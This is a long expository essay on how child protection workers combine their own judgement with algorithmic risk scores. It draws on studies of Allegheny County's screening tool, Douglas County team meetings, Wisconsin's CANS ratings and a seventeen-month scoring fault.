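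Workers can also make the opposite mistake. A team that wrongly believes the score covers the present call will leave the risk at 14 per cent when it should be 39. To avoid both errors, workers need to know what is in X. *The Value of Context* (Iakovlev and Liang, 2024) makes a similar point, that how well people and algorithms combine depends partly on whether people understand how their own information is correlated with the algorithm's.

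Economists use the term correlation neglect for treating overlapping sources as if they were independent. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) makes a related distinction between the value of an AI prediction on its own and its joint value with what the person already knows. A cruder score built from records a worker hasn't seen may add more than a very accurate score built from records the worker has already read.

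### Testing whether human judgement adds information

The likelihood ratios in the example were invented because nobody has a table of real ones for what callers say. Researchers can still test whether workers' private information is useful. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) does this by comparing cases that have the same X. If experts use nothing beyond X, their decisions among such cases should be unrelated to the outcomes, so if the decisions still predict the outcomes, the experts must be using other information.

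The procedure pairs up cases that have identical or nearly identical features. A computer then repeatedly swaps the two decisions within each pair at random and counts the errors each time. If the real decisions almost always produce fewer errors than the shuffled ones, chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three hospitals' emergency departments with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. Doctors decided whether to admit each patient. X consisted of the nine inputs to the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard risk score for such bleeding. A patient counted as having needed admission if they required an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to come back within 30 days.

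The doctors admitted 86 per cent of the patients, and 55 per cent of their decisions were correct by this measure. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been correct for 60 per cent, and would have caught 98 per cent of the patients who needed admission, compared with 99 per cent for the doctors. But the doctors also knew things that were not in the score. In 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs, swapping the two decisions would have added an error in 42 pairs and removed one in only 2. Alur and colleagues mention blood thinners as an example of what could explain this. These drugs make severe bleeding more likely, and a doctor can ask about them, but the score leaves them out.

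This result helps explain how Grove and Meehl's experts could have had extra information and still predicted less accurately than the formula. A person can have a useful fact but lose its benefit by weighing everything else badly. An agency therefore cannot tell from a comparison of overall accuracy whether its workers have useful information that the tool lacks.

The test gives weaker evidence about how often the extra information matters. A swap can change the number of errors only if the two patients had different decisions and different outcomes, so only 44 of those 1,000 pairs provide evidence. Matching is also easier on nine inputs than on the 126 weighted features of AFST version 2, where hardly any two families would match. Researchers could match families on the score instead, but then a positive result might mean only that workers had made better use of the same records.

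*Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) presents a method for combining algorithmic predictions with human judgement by finding groups of cases that an algorithm cannot tell apart but experts can, and bringing in human judgement for those groups. The researchers find that such groups can be identified in advance, even where the algorithm is more accurate on average.

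### Why selective labels complicate the test

In the hospital study, researchers could follow up the patients doctors sent home. Child protection agencies have a harder problem, known as selective labels, because some outcomes are recorded only for cases where the agency acted. *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening* (Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, 2018) reports that about 40 per cent of the 76,964 records in Allegheny County's historical data came from referrals the county had not screened in. In those cases, nobody knows whether an investigation at that point would have led to the child's removal from home.

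Suppose screeners decided which referrals to investigate by tossing a coin. Most removals would still come from the investigated referrals. In pairs of children with identical features, the coin toss would therefore seem to predict removal, and the test would wrongly indicate that the screeners had valuable private information. Excluding the screened-out referrals doesn't help, because the remaining cases all have the same decision, so there are no differing decisions to swap.

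Holstein and colleagues note that statistical corrections for selection assume that humans observe nothing relevant that the model lacks. The test is meant to find out whether that assumption is true. Suppose 100 referrals have identical features and an average risk of 14 per cent. The screeners listen to the calls and investigate the 50 that sound worse, where the risk is 20 per cent. The risk in the other 50 is 8 per cent. A correction that treats the two halves as alike will estimate the risk in the second half at 20 per cent as well.

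The developers of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool trained it on referrals that screeners had selected for investigation, so its probabilities describe families whose calls had, on average, worried screeners more than the calls they screened out. A screener who hears a worrying call and raises the tool's risk estimate by the full amount the call seems to justify may therefore count part of that worry twice, even if none of the tool's inputs describe the call.

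Bail researchers can partly get around selective labels by comparing lenient judges with strict ones, because courts often assign cases to judges more or less at random. Chouldechova and colleagues explain that this method doesn't carry over to Allegheny County, where call screeners and supervisors work side by side and their decisions are intertwined. Some outcomes do become known later, since 53 per cent of screened-out children were referred again within two years. Early checks suggested that the model also worked well for children who were re-referred soon afterwards and then screened in, but they may not be typical of all those screened out.

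Hospital records are a better source because they cover children whether or not anyone investigated. But an investigation may prevent the injury. If a screener correctly spots a child in danger and the investigator makes the home safe, the data will show a child who was investigated and never hurt, which looks like a false alarm. Alur and colleagues acknowledge that their test does not account for decisions that change the outcome.

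### More facts or better-chosen facts

Besides any private information they have, human decision-makers can choose which facts to look into for each person, whereas an algorithm uses the same list for everyone. Iakovlev and Liang model how much this flexibility is worth. In their model, both draw on the same long list of yes-or-no facts, and the algorithm uses a large fixed portion of it. The human decision-maker can take in fewer facts but can pick them to suit the case, as a doctor might ask one patient about sleep and another about money. Iakovlev and Liang assume, generously to the human, that the conversation always arrives at the facts that serve the individual best, and they call the resulting gain the value of context.

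They prove that if nobody knows beforehand how the extra facts bear on the outcome, the expected value of context shrinks towards zero as the number of facts grows. Anyone who wants an accurate assessment should then prefer the algorithm. If the person can use 10 per cent of the facts and the algorithm 90 per cent, this holds under mild conditions for 14 or more facts. The result is reversed for someone who dislikes risk and is paid according to the assessment, because a less informed assessor gives less extreme ratings.

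When there are 14 yes-or-no facts, the person learns one and the algorithm learns twelve. The facts can combine in 16,384 ways, and each combination may have a different outcome. The algorithm's twelve facts leave four combinations to average over, while the person's one fact leaves 8,192. An average over 8,192 combinations will usually be close to the overall average, whichever fact the person picks.

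The result can fail when only a few facts matter and the person can learn all of them. It can also fail when people already know what a fact means. Iakovlev and Liang give the example of a patient with possible thyroid disease who lived near Chernobyl during the 1986 nuclear accident. The broken leg and a child's account of being beaten last night are other examples.

The model also leaves out information that the algorithm cannot have, which is the main reason for having a worker as well as a score. The theorem therefore applies most directly to a screener's search of the files and has little bearing on the phone call. A team that spends three minutes picking out what seems relevant from a long family history is in much the same position as the person in the model, and it will probably do worse than a tool that processes the whole history.

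### What a piece of information is worth

Iakovlev and Liang compare a person with an algorithm, but a screening team has both. Guo and colleagues measure what one source of information adds to decisions that already draw on another. They calculate the best average result a perfectly rational person could achieve from the existing decisions alone, and then from those decisions plus the new information. The difference is the value of the new information. It is zero if the information is irrelevant or if the decisions already make full use of it.

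If we extend the worked example to 1,000 children with a 14 per cent risk, 140 of them will come to harm. We assume that the serious allegation is present for 60 per cent of those 140 and 15 per cent of the others. These shares are also invented, and give the same ratio of four. With the score alone, the team screens out everyone and misses all 140. At four penalty points for each missed child, the total is 560. If the team also knows about the allegation, it investigates 213 children, of whom 84 are in danger and 129 are not, and misses 56. With one point for each unnecessary investigation, the total is now 4 × 56 + 129, or 353 points. Knowing about the allegation therefore reduces the penalty by 207 points per 1,000 children.

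Such figures are upper limits, and people may fall well short of them. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which 5,524 people tried to spot faked videos. The AI's predictions contained about 65 per cent of the information value available for the task, and people's own judgements contained about 15 per cent. When people saw the AI's prediction before giving a final answer, their answers contained only about 30 per cent, less than half as much as the AI's predictions alone.

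Guo and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 421 people estimated house prices, first alone and then with help from one of two AI models. The models were about equally accurate, but one used two extra features that participants could see but not interpret, because the researchers had disguised the features' names and values. That model reduced people's average error by 6.2 percentage points, and the other reduced it by 6.0. When the screen highlighted where the model was adding something to human judgement, the reductions were 6.9 and 5.3 points. People may therefore gain little from a model's extra information unless they can tell where it adds to their own judgement. The researchers designed the task so that the AI would have something to add, and participants stood to earn a bonus of only a few dollars, so the effect sizes may not carry over to a hotline.

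### When the score predicts something else

Some objections to a score are not about missing information. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest identifying these with a thought experiment, the oracle test, in which an oracle predicts with perfect accuracy whether each child will be placed in foster care. Any concern that would remain with such an oracle is not about the quality of the prediction, and more data would not settle it.

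One such concern is timing, because a child's chance of being removed within two years doesn't show whether the child is safe tonight. Allegheny County's procedure has treated the two separately. Before seeing the score, call screeners rated risk as low, moderate or high, and safety as no threat, impending danger or present danger. The two hungry brothers might have a very low chance of ever entering foster care and still have nothing to eat this evening.

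A risk score also leaves out whether an investigation would help. Suppose an investigation would reduce one child's risk of harm from 40 per cent to 36 per cent, and another's from 15 per cent to 5 per cent. A perfect ranking by risk would put the first child higher, even though an investigation would reduce the second child's risk by 10 percentage points and the first's by only 4. As Chouldechova and colleagues point out, ordinary prediction models describe what happened under past practice and cannot show what would happen under a different decision. Grimon and Mills suggest that the Colorado teams may have been weighing this benefit, along with fairness and the legal limits on what the agency could do next, when they departed from the ranking.

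Removal may also be a biased measure of harm. Chouldechova and colleagues rebuilt version 1 of the AFST and checked it against investigated referrals. Among children who scored 20, courts later removed about 50 per cent of the Black children and 30 per cent of the White children. Race was missing information in the narrow statistical sense, because it helped to predict removal even after the score was known. The gap might reflect a difference in danger, or a difference in how agencies and courts treated the families. If the cause was different treatment, a worker who adjusted for race would predict removals better but would also bring the bias into the screening decision.

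A worker who knows something the score leaves out should revise the probability, but a worker with a different aim can accept the probability and still decide against the score. Anyone who later checks these decisions against removals will have trouble telling mistakes from decisions made for good reasons. If a supervisor sends someone to the brothers' home tonight and no court removes them in the next two years, the visit will count as a false alarm, even if the brothers were fed because of it.

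## What observation and interviews show about workers' awareness of the gaps

To correct a score properly, a worker has to know something about the family that the records lack, and which records the score already covers. Researchers who observed child protection staff at work found that the staff knew a great deal about the families but rather little about the tools.

The most detailed of these studies comes from Allegheny County. Kawakami and colleagues visited the screening office twice within two weeks and spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners (the office had 23 screener positions in 2019) and four supervisors. The screeners explained their thinking aloud as they worked, and all 13 participants gave interviews, which averaged 47 minutes.

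The researchers saw little use of the AFST relative to the hours they spent observing. They watched screeners take 32 calls, only 7 of which led to a recommendation using the tool, and watched two supervisors make 14 decisions in an hour and a half. Much of the evidence therefore comes from what staff said about their work.

### What the screeners knew about the families

One screener described a referral with a high score that seemed to come mainly from the father's records. The father was in jail and had no contact with the child, and the staff saw no other immediate danger, so they overrode the score. The AFST uses jail records, so the jail stay may have helped raise the score, even though to the screener it meant that the father was not in the home.

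In another referral, the score was low, but the caller gave worrying details about a relative who was visiting the child. The tool had no data on the visit, and the staff screened the referral in.

The researchers also watched a few screeners handle referrals whose high scores the screeners attributed to repeated calls, either from parents reporting each other during a dispute or from callers who had misunderstood a family from another culture. One screener said that parents in a custody battle eventually generate enough referrals for the tool to recommend an investigation, whatever the latest call is about. In another case, a screener decided that a parent's criminal record no longer mattered, given the clean decade since and other signs that the parent had "started a new life".

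Some of these reasons for departing from a score are better than others. The absent father and the visiting relative resemble Meehl's broken leg, because staff can check such facts and can be fairly sure what they mean. Custody disputes are harder to interpret. Some reports made during them may be malicious, but a child whose parents are fighting may also be in danger, and the screener has to judge a stranger's motives over the phone.

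The clean decade is the weakest reason, because the model may already include it. Version 2 counts recent months in jail, so a parent who has stayed out should score lower than a similar parent who was in jail last spring. A screener who then ignores the old record altogether may count the clean decade twice.

The screeners' own knowledge had gaps too. One pointed out that a father may not have seen his 15-year-old son since the boy was 3, and that the person running the score often cannot know this. Kawakami and colleagues did not follow the families afterwards, so their cases show that staff bring in facts the model lacks, but not whether this made the children safer.

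### What they knew about the tool

The county had been using the AFST for about five years by then, but most staff knew very little about what data it used. One screener asked the interviewer how it worked. Another wondered whether dead relatives could still affect a child's score. Several remembered training some years earlier on how to run the tool and view the score, but few recalled anyone telling them which features it used or how much each one counted.

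Managers had deliberately left these details out of the training because they and the tool's designers worried that staff who knew the features would alter the inputs to get the score they wanted. But the county published its methodology reports online, so anyone could look up the features.

*Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (Hornby Zeller Associates, 2018), an evaluation that the county commissioned, reports much more positive answers from an earlier survey of 18 call screeners, conducted in early 2017. Sixteen agreed that they understood the content of the data sources, 17 that they understood what the score predicted, and all 18 that they were adequately prepared to use the tool. The training was more recent then, and some of the staff will have changed since. But the main reason for the contrast is probably the type of question, since it is easier to agree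 that one understands the data sources than to list them.

Even in 2017, only half of the screeners were confident that the tool could assess risk accurately. One explained that it could not consider a family's individual circumstances, such as whether services were already improving the situation.

Without official information, staff ran their own experiments. After looking up a family's history, screeners would bet informally on what the score would be. They worked in an open office and discussed surprising results with colleagues, although the procedure assigns each referral to one screener and one supervisor. To find out how much one relative affected the score, they ran the tool without that person, then ran it again with the person included.

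Workers learned something from these experiments, but the results were sometimes confusing. One supervisor saw a score drop from 14 to 7 although nothing in the referral seemed to have changed. A screener told the researchers that allegations did not affect the score, then added caregiver substance abuse and neglect to a referral that had been about truancy, and saw the score rise.

The table compares the staff's main beliefs with what Kawakami and colleagues found in the model's documentation. The last column is an inference about the mistakes each belief could cause.

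| What staff believed | What the model does | Possible mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Past referrals raise the score | They do | Few, if staff discount only the referrals they have reason to doubt |
| Younger alleged victims raise the score | Largely true | Adding extra weight for a child's age |
| Contact with public services raises the score | True of some records, but public benefits left the model in 2018 | Lowering a score because of benefit records that it does not include |
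| More people in the referral raise the score | True of parents, alleged perpetrators and victims, but a larger number of children lowers it | Lowering a large family's score for its size |
| The present allegation has little or no effect (some staff) | The model has used the type of allegation since late 2018 | Counting the allegation twice |

Kawakami and colleagues cite separate behavioural health weights for substance abuse and neurotic disorders, a distinction the county dropped in 2018. At least part of their comparison therefore relies on version 1, which weakens it because the staff were using version 3.

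Staff who thought that more children raised the score may also have drawn the wrong conclusion from a correct observation. Because the screen shows only the highest score among the children, adding a child can raise the displayed score even if having more siblings lowers the prediction for each child. Adding an adult brings in that adult's whole record. One screener remembered a mother who had no history with the agency. Her referral became an automatic screen-in once staff added the father, who had a long history with the agency through his children with other women.

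The disagreement about the allegation matters most for decisions. One screener and one supervisor knew that the type of allegation counted, while another screener and two supervisors were unsure or thought it made little difference. Their doubts would have been justified in 2016, because Version 1 left the allegation out. Vaithianathan and colleagues thought this omission might have made Version 1 less credible to screeners, who had often relied on the allegation as their main guide.

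During the tool's first year, a member of the county's quality and analytics staff told the evaluators, Hornby Zeller Associates, that the score was not about the current allegation, and that this "needs to be said often because people forget". That stopped being true in late 2018, so anyone who remembered it and was not told about the change would have been mistaken. This may explain the two supervisors' doubts. Both recalled only training from years before, which is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it. The evaluators were also confused, since their report then states that the score does take the current allegation into account.

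Secrecy also did not stop people from adjusting the inputs. One participant, who believed that the allegation affected the score, avoided going "super crazy on allegations" during data entry if doing so might raise the score unfairly. Kawakami and colleagues doubt that withholding the details achieved its purpose, and found that it left staff distrustful and poorly equipped to use the tool. One screener expected to pay more attention to the score if staff knew more about where it came from.

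The county has since accepted part of this criticism. Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) plans a training module for new staff on the science behind the AFST, as well as individual feedback on which kinds of override improve or worsen decisions. That feedback would fill a gap, because screeners rarely find out what happened to a family after they disagreed with the tool.

### Pressure to agree with the score

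Staff sometimes followed the score even when they believed their own judgment was better. An analytics team held monthly meetings about how often staff overrode the high-risk protocol. Nobody knew of an official limit on overrides, but staff felt that they had exceeded an unspoken one in some months.

One supervisor said that when a high-risk notice comes with a minor allegation and no safety concern, the screener asks whether the referral has to go to an investigator. The supervisor talks it through with the screener because "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool". In such a case, the family is still investigated, even though both workers may know what the score leaves out.

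Overriding the protocol also takes more work than accepting it, because staff have to write an explanation. The designers intended this step to make people stop and think, but staff found it tedious and doubted that anyone read what they wrote. The tool also lets staff report scores that seem wrong or surprising, which Allegheny County Department of Human Services describes as an additional quality check. One worker said that the input "does not feel like a two-way street". Some staff who had reported scores said the replies merely explained why the score was right, and a few found the replies dismissive or even hostile.

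Several workers had given up sending feedback. Staff also said they disagreed with the tool less often than before and talked less with colleagues about its faults. A county might mistake a falling override rate for growing trust in the tool, when some staff had only stopped challenging its results.

There was also some pressure to screen referrals out. Investigators, who do not see the score, sometimes complained to a supervisor about referrals that the supervisor had screened in against their own judgement. The researchers watched the same supervisor screen out a referral with a score of 13, partly to spare the investigators. One screener guessed that the office would need at least 50 per cent more caseworkers if it always followed the tool.

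Pressure was only one reason workers relied on the score. All four supervisors and four of the screeners said it helped them when they were uncertain. One screener found it useful when a caller described a dirty house, because the screener's own reaction might be a moral judgement about how other people live.

However, what people say about their own reliance on the score may be misleading. One screener said the score had never changed their recommendations. The researchers then saw this screener switch from screening a referral out to screening it in after seeing a high score. The screener explained, "I have to recommend it", although the score was below the level at which the protocol applies.

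In its 2024 review, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services cites this study, among others, as a sign that staff use the AFST prudently and that it has not displaced human judgement. The unspoken limit on overrides and the screener's change of mind do not support that reading, though the cases of the absent father and the visiting relative do.

### Team meetings in Douglas County

Interviews depend on people's memories and on how they want to appear. Wildeman and colleagues avoided some of these problems by using recordings of real screening meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, soon after the county introduced its tool. The county filmed 52 meetings, and 41 of the recordings were usable. The transcripts cover 207 referrals, but only some of these went to teams that could see the score, because the county was running a randomised trial.

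Teams with access to the score were told to discuss the referral and reach an initial view before opening the tool. This order protects the team's independent judgement, but it also means that people saw the score when they already had a position to defend. Some screeners in Pittsburgh worked in the same order by choice. In the 2017 survey, three who did not use the score for their recommendations said they had made up their minds before running it.

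The Douglas County caseworkers had received more information than those in Pittsburgh. They all attended a three-hour training session, where they were told about the tool's two data sources and that it did not use the present referral. Even so, some did not know which records went into the score, and some admitted they had not read the training materials. Teams also expected parents' criminal records to raise the score, although the tool has no criminal justice data. The mistake is understandable, because teams look up court records and child welfare history in the same part of the meeting.

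Like the Pittsburgh screeners, these teams made a game of guessing the score. In one meeting, a caseworker guessed 8 and a colleague guessed 15. The first caseworker asked whether the family had much history, heard that it was "not too bad", and stuck with 8.

When a very high or very low score agreed with the team's view, someone would remark that it made sense and the team would move on. Scores in the middle frustrated people. One team that could not decide on a complicated referral opened the tool, saw an 8 and felt that it didn't help. A caseworker in another meeting called a 12 "a very neutral number".

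But a score of 8 indicated a low risk of removal. In Douglas County, children with scores below 9 had less than a 5 per cent chance of removal within two years. The screen displayed these percentages next to the score, but the teams never discussed them. They seem to have treated high scores as a reason to investigate, low scores as a reason to close the case, and scores in between as uninformative. Kawakami and colleagues found the same difficulty in Pittsburgh with scores between about 10 and 14. An agency with a threshold of 20 per cent, as in the earlier worked example, could take an 8 as a fairly clear indication that the risk was below its threshold, at least until it considered the new allegation.

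When the score contradicted a team's view, caseworkers usually looked for faults in the tool and kept their decision. They argued that it gave too much weight to the past or to particular risk factors such as alcohol, or that it lacked context. One meeting concerned a child who had been injured in an altercation with their mother and whose family had a criminal history. A caseworker said the team would assign the referral for investigation whatever the score was, and that without the earlier history the score would have been a 1.

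Wildeman and colleagues found only two decisions that changed because of a high score. In one, the team had decided to screen out an allegation of physical abuse that lacked important details. After seeing a score of 16, a caseworker pointed out that nobody could rule out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts, and urged the others to reconsider. In the other, the team had screened out an allegation of sexual abuse because the child already had an open referral. After seeing a score of 20, a caseworker felt uncomfortable with that decision and messaged the colleagues responsible for the open referral to propose a single investigation of both. In both cases, the score gave the team no new facts about the child but led them to take what they had already heard more seriously.

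The researchers also found no significant association between a referral's score and whether teams screened it in. They take this as a sign that the scores rarely led anyone to reconsider. But if the teams had been judging the risk of removal themselves, they should have screened in more high-scoring referrals even without looking at the tool. The teams were probably deciding largely on other grounds, such as whether the allegation met the legal definition of abuse or neglect.

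The estimate is also imprecise. The 95 per cent confidence interval ranges from the odds of an investigation being about 60 per cent lower at a score of 15 than at a score of 5 to their being about 80 per cent higher.

### Whether "it lacks context" identifies a real gap

The Douglas County tool never uses information from the current call, so caseworkers could have complained about missing context in every meeting. Wildeman and colleagues saw them do so only when they disagreed with the score. This suggests that caseworkers often used the complaint to justify a decision they had already made.

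A more charitable explanation is that busy teams have little reason to discuss missing context when the score and the call support the same decision, since the context matters only if it could change that decision. A fairer test would check each explanation workers give for disagreeing with the score, to see whether the tool lacked the fact they cite and whether that fact explains the disagreement.

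The child's injury passes this test because it was mentioned in the call, the tool could not use it, and it is an obvious reason to investigate. In another meeting, a caseworker's explanation for a low score was only partly right. The caseworker thought the score was low because the family's history contained only a drink-driving charge, while the real concern was more recent trouble after a divorce. The tool did lack information about the recent trouble, but it also had no criminal justice data, so the charge probably did not count towards the score either.

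A third team screened out a referral with a score of 19 on the grounds that the earlier reports and the parents' substance use "are from the past" and that the agency had already investigated them. The tool already had all the information the team mentioned. The score summarizes this kind of history, and the team gave it less weight than the model did. Grove and Meehl distrusted such overrides, in which people reweigh facts that the formula already includes. The team may still have been right to screen out the referral if the new allegation fell short of the legal standard, but that would be a different argument from the one it gave.

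Another referral that scored 19 involved suspected neglect. A caseworker argued that the score was too high because the boy had soap to wash with, even if only in small pieces, and had eventually got home from school. The caseworker also said they had not heard that he was malnourished. The details about the soap and the journey home came from the call, but the remark about malnourishment relied on what the caller had not mentioned. That is weaker evidence because callers often leave out important details or do not know them.

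The mistaken belief that the tool uses criminal records could lead to a more predictable error. A caseworker who thinks a parent's convictions have raised the score may lower it to compensate, when any adjustment should be upwards. Teams can therefore be right that the tool lacks context but wrong about why a particular family's score is high or low.

Transcripts record what people say to each other during an actual decision, so they are better evidence of how teams argue than interviews are. They cannot show an influence that nobody mentions, such as a caseworker deferring to a high score without saying so. The Pittsburgh screener's change of mind shows that people may not recognise such an influence in themselves. Comparing teams with and without the score can reveal it, which was the purpose of the trial.

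The caseworkers also knew that researchers would study the recordings. They chatted freely about their personal lives, so heavy self-censorship seems unlikely. The larger problem is that the recordings come from one county in the tool's early days. The county has since updated the tool and, during the pandemic, changed how its teams met.

In *A Case Study of Algorithmic Decision-Making in Child Welfare Agencies*, Farley, Loper and colleagues (2023) report similar views from two unnamed counties. They carried out 26 interviews and seven observations, and checked their findings in focus groups with 39 people. Staff, especially supervisors, valued the tool as extra information and as a form of accountability, but said that they had a limited understanding of it and that its output often fitted poorly with the content of the referral or with the law. The paper describes supervisors opening the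 tool in team meetings while a research study was under way, which would fit the Colorado counties, so this may be further evidence about the same few workplaces. Like the other studies, this one did not measure what happened to the children.

### When workers enter the data themselves

The AFST and the Douglas County tool take their data from existing records, so a worker with extra information can only argue with the result. Other tools calculate a result from ratings that workers enter, so workers can also use what they know when choosing the ratings. Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector*, studied such a tool at an agency in the American Midwest that provides child welfare services under a state contract. They observed 55 meetings and interviewed 20 staff over eight months. Saxena and Guha (2023),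 in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, describe two years of fieldwork with 80 meetings and 20 interviews, and identify the state as Wisconsin. The two papers quote what appear to be some of the same interviewees, so they are best treated as one body of evidence.

The tool is called Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths (CANS). Every six months, a caseworker rates a foster child on 104 items, mainly using information from the foster parents about the last 30 days. From these ratings, the software recommends mental health services and a level of foster home, and calculates how much the state will pay the foster parents.

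Staff knew that the form had no place for the people or events that trigger a child's distress, or for the quality of the child's relationships. One consultant described a child who became severely unwell around the holidays every year, so that one of the foster parents had to leave work to provide full-time care. The form could not record an expected crisis before it happened, so staff raised the ratings in advance.

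Caseworkers also raised ratings to get foster families more money. The payment goes up with the child's needs, and 17 of the 20 interviewees described CANS as the "rate-setting tool". Good foster homes are scarce, and caseworkers feared that a family who received too little would give up the child. New staff learned from experienced colleagues how to produce a higher payment without attracting attention. Under the payment formula, a good home would also receive less money at the next assessment if the child improved there.

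When workers raise a rating because they foresee a crisis, they add information that the tool lacked, but when they raise it to keep a foster family, they make the data less accurate. The two changes look the same in the file, so anyone who later trained a model on these records could not separate them. The agency also uses a second tool, which tracks a child's progress in seven areas. Having learned from the first tool, its leaders refused to combine these ratings into a single number because they expected staff to manipulate it.

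The Wisconsin evidence shows that the Allegheny managers had reason to fear manipulation. But the Wisconsin caseworkers entered every rating themselves, had a financial reason to change them, and had no accepted way to depart from the result. Allegheny screeners can ask a supervisor for an override, and the software fills in nearly all the features from existing records, so screeners can influence little more than the type of allegation and the list of people in the referral. Keeping the features secret could therefore prevent only a little manipulation, and it left some staff unaware that the score already included the allegation they were about to add.

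## What records of past decisions show about overrides

Agencies record each screening decision along with its date, its risk score and what happened next, so researchers can study thousands of overrides without having observed them. The records show how much decisions varied with the score, but not why staff made them. A software fault in Allegheny County made the link between scores and decisions easier to test, because for 17 months staff saw many scores that differed from what the model should have produced.

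### Seventeen months of wrong scores

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied referrals from August 2016, when version 1 of the AFST went live, to December 2017. During this period, the queries that fetched a family's records sometimes returned zero when the true value was higher, so a child with four past referrals could enter the model with none. The county later discovered and disclosed the fault.

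The researchers recalculated the features from the stored records to find out what scores staff should have seen, then compared these with the scores shown on screen. The recalculated scores are a good but imperfect benchmark because records change after a call. For example, if staff later name a different person as the alleged perpetrator, the score will change even though there was no error at the time of the call. Nobody has managed to reproduce the fault.

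In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, a longer 2022 paper with the same main title, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova reanalysed the data with stronger statistical methods. They examined 10,946 referrals in which staff had a real choice, excluding allegations that the law requires the county to investigate and families already under investigation. The score on screen matched the recalculated score in only 22 per cent of these referrals. It was too low in 53 per cent and too high in 24 per cent. Most errors were small, and the researchers report that 10 per cent of cases were off by more than five points. Rittenhouse and colleagues write that the fault affected only a small fraction of referrals, which is hard to reconcile with these counts unless they disregard the smaller errors.

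When the high-risk notice appeared, the default was to screen in, so even a small error near the notice's cut-off could matter. The table shows how often the notice appeared when it should have.

| | Notice should have appeared | Notice should not have appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Notice appeared | 891 referrals | 41 referrals |
| No notice appeared | 1,958 referrals | 8,056 referrals |

More than two-thirds of the referrals that qualified for the notice did not receive it. False notices were rare, because a query that wrongly returns zero usually lowers the score. Such an error could also raise the score, since some records, such as certain benefit payments, lowered it in version 1.

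### How staff responded to the wrong scores

De-Arteaga and colleagues found that referrals with the same displayed score had very different chances of an investigation depending on whether the score was correct, so staff were not simply following the number on the screen. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, staff screened in almost 60 per cent of the referrals whose score was too low, but only about 30 per cent of the others. They screened in referrals that qualified for the high-risk notice at roughly the same rate whatever score appeared, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low.

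Staff were also less likely to follow false notices, though the evidence for this is weaker. They screened in 66 per cent of all referrals with a high-risk notice and 57 per cent of those with a false one. The later paper counts only 41 false notices. If the 57 per cent figure is based on a similar number, its margin of error is about 15 points either way, so chance could easily explain the nine-point difference.

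Fogliato and colleagues compared referrals that had the same correct score, adjusting for the month, the call screener and the type of allegation. The odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times as high when the displayed score was too low as when it was correct. Staff guided mainly by the displayed score would have investigated less often when it was too low.

False notices seemed to have some influence. The odds of an investigation were about 2.4 times as high with a false notice as without one, although this result narrowly missed the researchers' strict threshold for statistical significance. Fewer of the resulting investigations led the county to open or reopen a case. Fogliato and colleagues see a hint of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation when other available information contradicts it.

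These findings are compatible. Staff seem to have screened in referrals with a false high-risk notice less often than those with a correct notice, but more often than similar referrals with no notice. They were better at catching a score that was too low than at overriding a false notice. The county's procedure may explain this, because anyone could recommend investigating a family with a low score, but staff needed a supervisor's approval to screen out a referral with a high-risk notice.

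### Why this doesn't prove that staff checked the scores

The most natural explanation is that staff compared the score with other information. They had heard the call and could still open the family's records. Kawakami and colleagues later saw screeners in the same office read a family's history before running the tool. If the two hungry brothers had four past referrals and the faulty query returned none, the screen might have shown a 12 instead of a 17, but the four referrals would still have been in the file.

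However, a screener who read the file and recommended an investigation may not have suspected that the score was wrong. Neither paper reports that staff noticed the fault, and De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff might have noticed it if the tool had displayed its inputs. A screener who ignored the score completely and relied on the call and the file would have produced much the same pattern in the data.

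Staff as a group paid attention to the tool. Fogliato and colleagues found that after it was introduced, staff screened in 77 per cent of referrals that qualified for the high-risk notice, up from 65 per cent, and 49 per cent of the rest, down from 61 per cent. The total changed less, probably because staffing limits how many families the county can investigate. The share of screened-in referrals that the county accepted for services also rose, from 14 to 17 per cent.

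Another problem is that the fault did not affect families at random. A query that wrongly returns zero can change a score only if the family has some history that it should have counted. Fogliato and colleagues could partly predict the size of the error from the other data on a referral, and they acknowledge that families with understated scores may have been in more danger than other families whose correct scores were the same. Staff may have been responding to that danger without noticing a conflict with the score.

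The outcomes of the investigations suggest that staff were often right to screen in referrals whose scores were understated. Among screened-in referrals with a displayed score of 11 to 15, investigators accepted for services more than half of those with understated scores, compared with 15 per cent of the others. But investigators could read the same family history as the screeners, so their decisions are not a fully independent check. The comparison also excludes all the families that staff screened out.

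Staff could also correct for this fault unusually easily because it left the original records intact. If the county had merged two people's files by mistake, the screener would have read the same false history that went into the score. The study is therefore better evidence that staff can use records a tool has misread than that they have information no database contains. To get the same protection, an agency would have to give staff access to the records behind the score and enough time to read them.

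### Racial gaps with and without the workers

Overrides also affect which families the county investigates. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, compared decisions made with the AFST to those that would have resulted from a simple rule: screen in every child with a score of 15 or more and screen out the rest. The decisions analysed run from January 2015 to May 2018.

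This rule would have screened in 71 per cent of Black children and 51 per cent of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. Staff who had the score screened in 62 per cent of Black children and 53 per cent of white children, a gap of 9 points. The researchers chose a cut-off of 15 because the screen labelled scores of 15 or more as high risk, and because the rule would then have screened in about as many children as the staff did. A cut-off of 15 gives nearly the largest gap of any from 10 to 20, but the rule's gap was larger than the staff's at every cut-off the researchers tried.

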